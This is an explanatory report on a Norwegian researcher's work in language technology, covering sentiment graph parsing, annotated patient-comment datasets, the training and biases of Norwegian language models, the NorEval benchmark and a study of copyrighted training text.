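The graph parser showed clear gains for holders and targets, but none over RACL-BERT for expressions. Its 1.6-point gain for targets with polarity was not statistically significant, and neither were several of the corresponding gains in the English, Basque and Catalan datasets. However, the parser was at a disadvantage because RACL-BERT could adjust its underlying language model during training. The graph parser's main advantage is that it tries to identify the whole opinion, though with a score of 31.2 it was still far from doing so reliably.

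Syntax helped here too. The opinion parser had crudely treated the last word of each phrase as its head. When Barnes and colleagues used an ordinary dependency parser to choose the heads, the score for whole opinions rose by an average of 2.22 points across the five datasets and 4.2 points across the three non-English ones. The change made the opinion parser worse at finding the separate parts of an opinion, so the benefit came from connecting them better.

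The conversion to arrows between single words loses information in the rare cases when two arrows connect the same pair of words in the same direction. The group removed this step a year later in *Direct parsing to sentiment graphs* (Samuel, Barnes and colleagues, 2022). Their new parser produced the opinion graph straight from the text and compared favourably with the earlier parsers. Fernández-González (2023) also built on the 2021 idea, in *Structured Sentiment Analysis as Transition-based Dependency Graph Parsing*, but went back to reading the sentence once from left to right, as MaltParser does, and found this more efficient than the best parsers that score every arrow.

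### What patients say about their care

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health surveys patients every year and receives tens of thousands of written comments. Its staff read a random sample of 500 from each survey, and most of the rest go unused. Its project *Strengthening the patient voice in health service evaluation*, led by Øyvind Andresen Bjertnæs, aims to change this and runs from March 2022 to the end of 2026.

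In *Mixed Feelings*, Rønningstad, Storset and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' reviews with 7,693 sentences from patients' comments on general practitioners and mental healthcare. The comments were more colloquial. Negative sentences tended to be much longer than positive ones in the comments, but not in the reviews.

*From Pain to Praise* (Storset, Jelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest dataset, 2,382 annotated comments from the same two services. The team included Øvrelid, Velldal and health researchers from the institute. They chose from 25 topics, such as medication or waiting times, and recorded whether the patient was positive, negative or mixed about each. For example, "HARD TO GET IN TOUCH WITH THE GP OFFICE!!!!!" is negative about telephone and digital communication. They did not mark holders or exact targets, partly because removing names and other details had left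 many targets meaningless.

Three health researchers did the annotation. In a trial round, their average agreement was only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. After a workshop and clearer guidelines, it rose to 0.80, even though two annotators counted as agreeing on a comment only if they chose exactly the same set of labels.

The researchers then trained two of the Norwegian language models to find the topics and polarities. NorBERT3 has 353 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and classifies text, while NorMistral-11B has about 11 billion and generates it. These are the best F-scores each reached with the full set of topics:

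| Model | General practitioners | Mental healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| NorBERT3, trained on the comments | 60.76 | 67.77 |
| NorMistral-11B, instructions only | 27.92 | 32.31 |
| NorMistral-11B, with two examples | 35.96 | 34.84 |
| NorMistral-11B, trained on the comments | 47.13 | 52.93 |

The smaller model, NorBERT3, performed much better than NorMistral. Without training, NorMistral often broke the required format and produced topics that were not on the list. Training mostly fixed this, but the model then overused the most common topics. NorBERT3 had trouble with rare topics, which is unsurprising when "language" has only 13 examples. Some of its errors were debatable. When one patient wished that staff spent more evenings in the living room, the annotators chose only time with professionals as the topic, while NorBERT3 also chose the psychosocial environment.

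This is weak evidence about large language models in general. The test included only one, NorMistral-11B, which is small by current standards, and Storset and colleagues did not compare prompts systematically. They also cite a 2024 study of an English patient forum in which GPT-3.5, given a few examples, did best.

Earlier tests by the Oslo group were discouraging too, but they used models that are now old. In *It's Difficult to Be Neutral*, Mæhlum, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tried two open Norwegian models as annotators of patient comments. Without being given examples, both models separated positive from negative comments fairly well, but neither matched people once neutral and mixed comments were included. In *A GPT among Annotators*, Rønningstad, Velldal and Øvrelid (2024) had ChatGPT label the overall sentiment towards people and organisations in Norwegian texts. Its agreement with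 the final human labels was 0.425, too low for ChatGPT's labels to be of much use.

The patient comments are too sensitive to publish, even without names. Øvrelid has also worked on making sensitive English-language texts safe to share. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison, Øvrelid and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark what a program should mask in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to hide a particular person's identity. They marked direct identifiers, such as a name or case number, and details that could identify the person in combination, such as a date, a town and a profession. The benchmark measures protection by the share of these that a program masks, and a name counts as masked only if every mention of it is masked. A program could get a perfect score on this measure by masking the whole judgment, so the benchmark also measures how much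 of the masking was necessary, and it penalizes needlessly masking informative words more than predictable ones.

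## What has her work on Norwegian language models found, and what has she said about their limits?

Language models learn about every word from the text around it, much as the classifier in Øvrelid's thesis did for nouns. She began working on these models partly through a series of studies with Kutuzov and Velldal on how words change over time.

### Words that change their neighbours

The studies used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those in neural parsers, similar for words used in similar ways. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

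cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. To trace a change of meaning, researchers can train embeddings on texts from different periods and check whether a word has new neighbours. In older English texts "cell" is close to "prison", while in newer ones it is also close to "phone".

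In *Temporal dynamics of semantic relations in word embeddings*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2017) used embeddings to predict who takes part in armed conflicts. They returned to the problem in 2019 with *One-to-X Analogical Reasoning on Word Embeddings*, which used news texts. An ordinary analogy puzzle, such as "Paris is to France as Oslo is to what?", has one answer, but a question about the armed groups in a country can have several.

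An embedding of this kind has one list of numbers per word, so it mixes river banks with banks that lend money. A language model such as BERT calculates a new list for each occurrence, based on the rest of the sentence. *Contextualized embeddings for semantic change detection* (Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid, 2022) draws lessons from using lists from language models to detect changes in word meaning. With both kinds of list, a change in a word's surroundings can be mistaken for a change in its meaning. After a change of government, for example, "president" appears beside a new name but still means the same thing.

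### Why train a Norwegian model?

The group trained its first NorBERT models in 2020. *Large-Scale Contextualised Language Modelling for Norwegian* by Kutuzov, Barnes and colleagues (2021) is the main early paper on NorLM, the group's initiative to build language models for Norwegian. Velldal (2024) reports in *Large Language Models at University of Oslo* that a model with 100 million parameters took two months to train at the time on Saga, a Norwegian computing cluster.

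In early 2023 the group got access to LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that was then the fastest in Europe. Training the same model there took six hours, and training one with 7 billion parameters took two weeks. The group trained three models of that size, mostly on text from the National Library's Norwegian Colossal Corpus and the web, with some programming code. It trained NorBLOOM and one version of NorMistral from scratch. For the other NorMistral, it started with Mistral-7B, which the French company Mistral AI had trained mainly on English, and continued the training in Norwegian. This "warm-started" version did best in the group's tests at the time.

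Velldal told the journalist Gina Aakre that the three models were trained on over 30 billion words, which the researchers ran through six times. Aakre (2024) reports in *Big steps towards a Norwegian answer to ChatGPT* that Norwegian made up 0.1% of ChatGPT's training text.

Velldal argued for open Norwegian models mostly because they give users control. A hospital may not be able to send patient data to a foreign company, but it can run an open model on its own machines. Kutuzov argued for them because he thought the big companies' models reflected American values and mixed English expressions into their Norwegian. Both arguments are still reasonable, but neither means that a Norwegian model will be better at a given task.

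The University of Oslo, the National Library and NorwAI each had their own language models. LTG was a partner in NorwAI but took no part in the centre's work on large models. Jon Atle Gulla, who directs NorwAI, reports in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond* that organisations which tried the centre's models were mostly positive, though several commented that the models could not generally replace the large international ones. He adds that they were never intended to.

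The Oslo group next trained NorMistral-11B, the larger of the two models later tried on patient comments. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024), by David Samuel, Vladislav Mikhailov, Øvrelid and four colleagues, describes how they continued training an existing model in three stages. It covers Bokmål, Nynorsk and Northern Sámi, which has far less text than the other two.

### Two ways to be biased about jobs

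Kutuzov also told Aakre that American models match a more stereotypical division of jobs between men and women than Norway has. Øvrelid had studied this subject with Samia Touileb and Velldal in *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (2022) and *Measuring normative and descriptive biases in language models using census data* (2023).

A model can be too low by one of the two kinds of bias in that title and too high by the other. Suppose that 80% of a country's nurses are women, and that a model completes "The nurse said that ___ was tired" with "she" 65% of the time. That figure is 15 points too low by a descriptive standard, which compares the model with the census, and 15 points too high by a normative standard that requires an even split. Kutuzov's complaint is descriptive. A model that satisfied him could still be a poor choice for sorting job applications,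 because a program used for that purpose should not reproduce the gender split in the census.

### Ten thousand questions

By 2025 the group was putting much of its effort into testing models. In most existing Norwegian question-answering tests, the model answered questions about a text it was given, and some tests were unedited machine translations from English. *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues, 2025) introduced four new datasets with about 10,500 questions in Bokmål and Nynorsk. Øvrelid and Velldal were among the five authors.

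The public broadcaster NRK supplied nearly half of the questions, from more than 500 of its online quizzes. For the rest, native speakers translated and adapted well-known English tests or wrote new questions in the same style. One English question asks where the president would issue a decree to ban snakes. Norway has no president, so the Norwegian version has the prime minister proposing a law and omits the White House from the options.

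In the multiple-choice tests the model doesn't write anything. The researchers calculate how probable it makes each possible answer and count the most probable one as its choice. They tested 11 open models with several differently worded prompts and kept each model's best result, which makes the scores slightly flattering. These are the highest percentages of correct answers by any model:

| Type of question | Bokmål | Nynorsk | Random guessing |
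|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science | 80.5 | 77.8 | 25 |
| Common misconceptions | 74.6 | 73.7 | about 25 |
| NRK quizzes | 57.9 | 65.9 | about 27 |
| Common sense | 54.2 | 43.2 | 20 |

Common sense was the hardest area tested. The two smallest models, with 3 billion parameters, often scored close to random guessing across all the tests.

The original Mistral-7B, with no extra Norwegian training, scored highest in the first two rows. The warm-started NorMistral, which had that training, scored higher than Mistral on the NRK quizzes in Bokmål (57.9 against 42.5) and on common sense (51.3 against 41.2). But it scored lower on elementary science with four worked examples in the prompt (51.3 against 80.5) and on misconceptions (55.5 against 74.6). The extra training apparently added knowledge of Norway at the expense of other abilities. The science test is also easier for a foreign model than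 it looks, because the sample prompt includes the fact needed to answer the question.

Mikhailov and colleagues conclude that most models do better in Bokmål. Ten of the 11 did so on common-sense questions, but only 95 of those questions were in Nynorsk, so a score of 43% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. On the NRK quizzes, all but Mistral-7B did better in Nynorsk. The Nynorsk set had only 1,330 questions, against 3,600 in Bokmål, so its questions may have been easier. A fair comparison would need the same questions in both standards.

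Their other conclusion, that models often give untruthful answers, rests partly on a weak measure. When the models had to write answers to questions such as what happens to your nose if you lie, none scored above 30 out of 100. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a correct answer written by a person. This means a true answer that is worded differently scores badly, and a false one can score well if it differs from the correct answer only by a "not". The researchers left human evaluation for later.

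Øvrelid has also worked on this problem in news summaries. In *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization*, You, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2025) propose checking whether a summary reports the same events as the article and as summaries written by people. This is closer to what a reader wants from a summary than counting shared words, but it depends on identifying the events correctly.

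### NorEval

The four datasets became part of a larger collection, which Mikhailov, Enstad and colleagues (2025) describe in *NorEval*. The collection has 24 datasets, 16 in Bokmål and eight in Nynorsk, and covers nine kinds of task, from correcting grammar to following instructions. An estimated 10–15% of Norwegians use Nynorsk, and at least a quarter of the state's written information must be in it, so a model that works only in Bokmål is of limited use to the public sector.

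People wrote or translated all the datasets. Five were new, including tests of punctuation and of completing Norwegian idioms. Native speakers also wrote more than 100 prompts, because a model's score can depend heavily on the wording.

A score of 60% is good on a test with five options and poor on one with two. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores before averaging them:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)

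On a test with four options, 62.5% correct becomes 50. They also ranked the 19 models on each task and gave points for each place, a method known as Borda's count. NorMistral-11B came first by both methods. It had started from Mistral-Nemo-12B, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the further training did. These are their rescaled scores, rounded to whole numbers:

| Task | Mistral-Nemo-12B | NorMistral-11B |
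|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 26 | 43 |
| Sentiment | 76 | 82 |
| Common sense | 25 | 45 |
| Truthfulness | 30 | 23 |
| Knowledge of Norway and the world | 55 | 65 |
| Reading comprehension | 63 | 60 |
| Summarisation | 51 | 52 |
| Following instructions | 34 | 46 |
| Translation | 67 | 73 |
| Average of all nine | 48 | 54 |

This is the best evidence in the group's work that a small language benefits from its own model. The further training still lowered scores for truthfulness and reading, but far less than it did for the 7-billion-parameter version. NorMistral-11B also had the best Nynorsk score on common sense, 51.6%, compared with 43.2% in the earlier study. However, the Swedish model GPT-SW3, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better on the Norwegian language tasks.

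#### Compared with people

Twelve volunteers with higher degrees and a background in language technology answered 50 questions from each of five Bokmål datasets. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used. The best models scored 10 points below the volunteers on multiple-choice reading comprehension, 13.3 below on misconceptions, 15.2 below on elementary science and 17.8 below on common sense. On punctuation, one of NorwAI's models scored 1.2 points above the volunteers.

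Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so the lead on punctuation is not meaningful and the 10-point gap is only five questions. A majority of three specialists is also a demanding standard. The volunteers included Petter Mæhlum and Victoria Langø, who had helped create some of the tests, which may have raised the human scores a little. There was no human comparison for Nynorsk.

#### When instructions make things worse

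Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on examples of requests and good replies. This step, called instruction tuning, helped with some tasks in NorEval and badly hurt others. The warm-started NorMistral's score for following instructions rose from 14.6 to 56.1, but its translation score fell from 72.0 to 30.5.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 replies from the tuned models on four language and translation tasks. In 23% of them the model switched language, for example to English, Swedish or Danish, and in another 26% it added unnecessary text, such as an offer of more help. Only 13% were wrong answers to a task the model had otherwise handled as intended. Much of the drop therefore came from replies in the wrong form. The researchers thought better prompts could fix some of it, though a reply in the wrong language is still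 a fault for the user.

For open-ended writing, another language model, Llama 3.3, compared the replies in pairs and rated the tuned NorMistral and Mistral-Nemo highest. But when ties were allowed, it agreed with human judges in only half the cases, and that check used just 48 comparisons, so this ranking deserves less weight than the other results.

NorEval tested 19 open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It is a good guide to what an organisation could run on its own machines in the spring of 2025. It did not cover the large commercial models of the time, and its scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do in Norwegian.

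### Books, newspapers and payment

NorEval grew out of Mímir, a national project in which LTG, NorwAI and the National Library measured the value of copyrighted text to language models. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and 17 colleagues, including Øvrelid, reported the results in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2025). They found that adding books and newspapers to the training data tended to improve the models, whereas adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The result for fiction may have more to do with the tests, which leaned towards facts and everyday language tasks.

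The researchers suggested that such experiments could inform a scheme to pay authors. Norway has since started paying newspapers. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* ("First language models trained on Norwegian newspapers") reported that the National Library was due to launch new models on 10 August 2026, trained partly on the newspapers' copyrighted text, with government money to compensate them. *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026), from the media companies' association Mediebedriftene, confirms the launch. The government's commission also covers Sámi languages, but some of these have too little digital text to train a model, according to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*. The National Library, NorwAI and LTG have jointly applied for funding for a research centre.

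### Her own statements

Øvrelid does not appear to have given her personal views on the limits of language models in interviews or opinion pieces. Her university publication list includes two pieces for general readers from 2021, written with Velldal and Claes Lyth Walsø. One appeared on the news site forskning.no under a headline meaning "Now machines can interpret what you feel and think", which suggests it is about sentiment analysis rather than language models in general.

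Her joint papers discuss limits, including one in the tests themselves. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that models may have seen the answers to the NRK quizzes during training, because the quizzes are online, and that this could affect the scores. The risk is greater for models trained on newer web text, and much smaller for questions that the annotators wrote or translated themselves.

In *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models combine things they have learned separately. They connected the models to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items, an approach that resembles Integreat's. The methods they tested had trouble with new combinations of familiar parts and with sequences of lengths that had not occurred in training, though later methods may do better.

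Idioms pose the opposite problem, because their meaning does not follow from their parts. In *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with epsilon-compositionality*, Wold, Simon, Velldal and Øvrelid (2026) measured how far a phrase's embedding departs from the embedding predicted from its parts. Most of the models they tested distinguished idioms from ordinary phrases, some much better than others.
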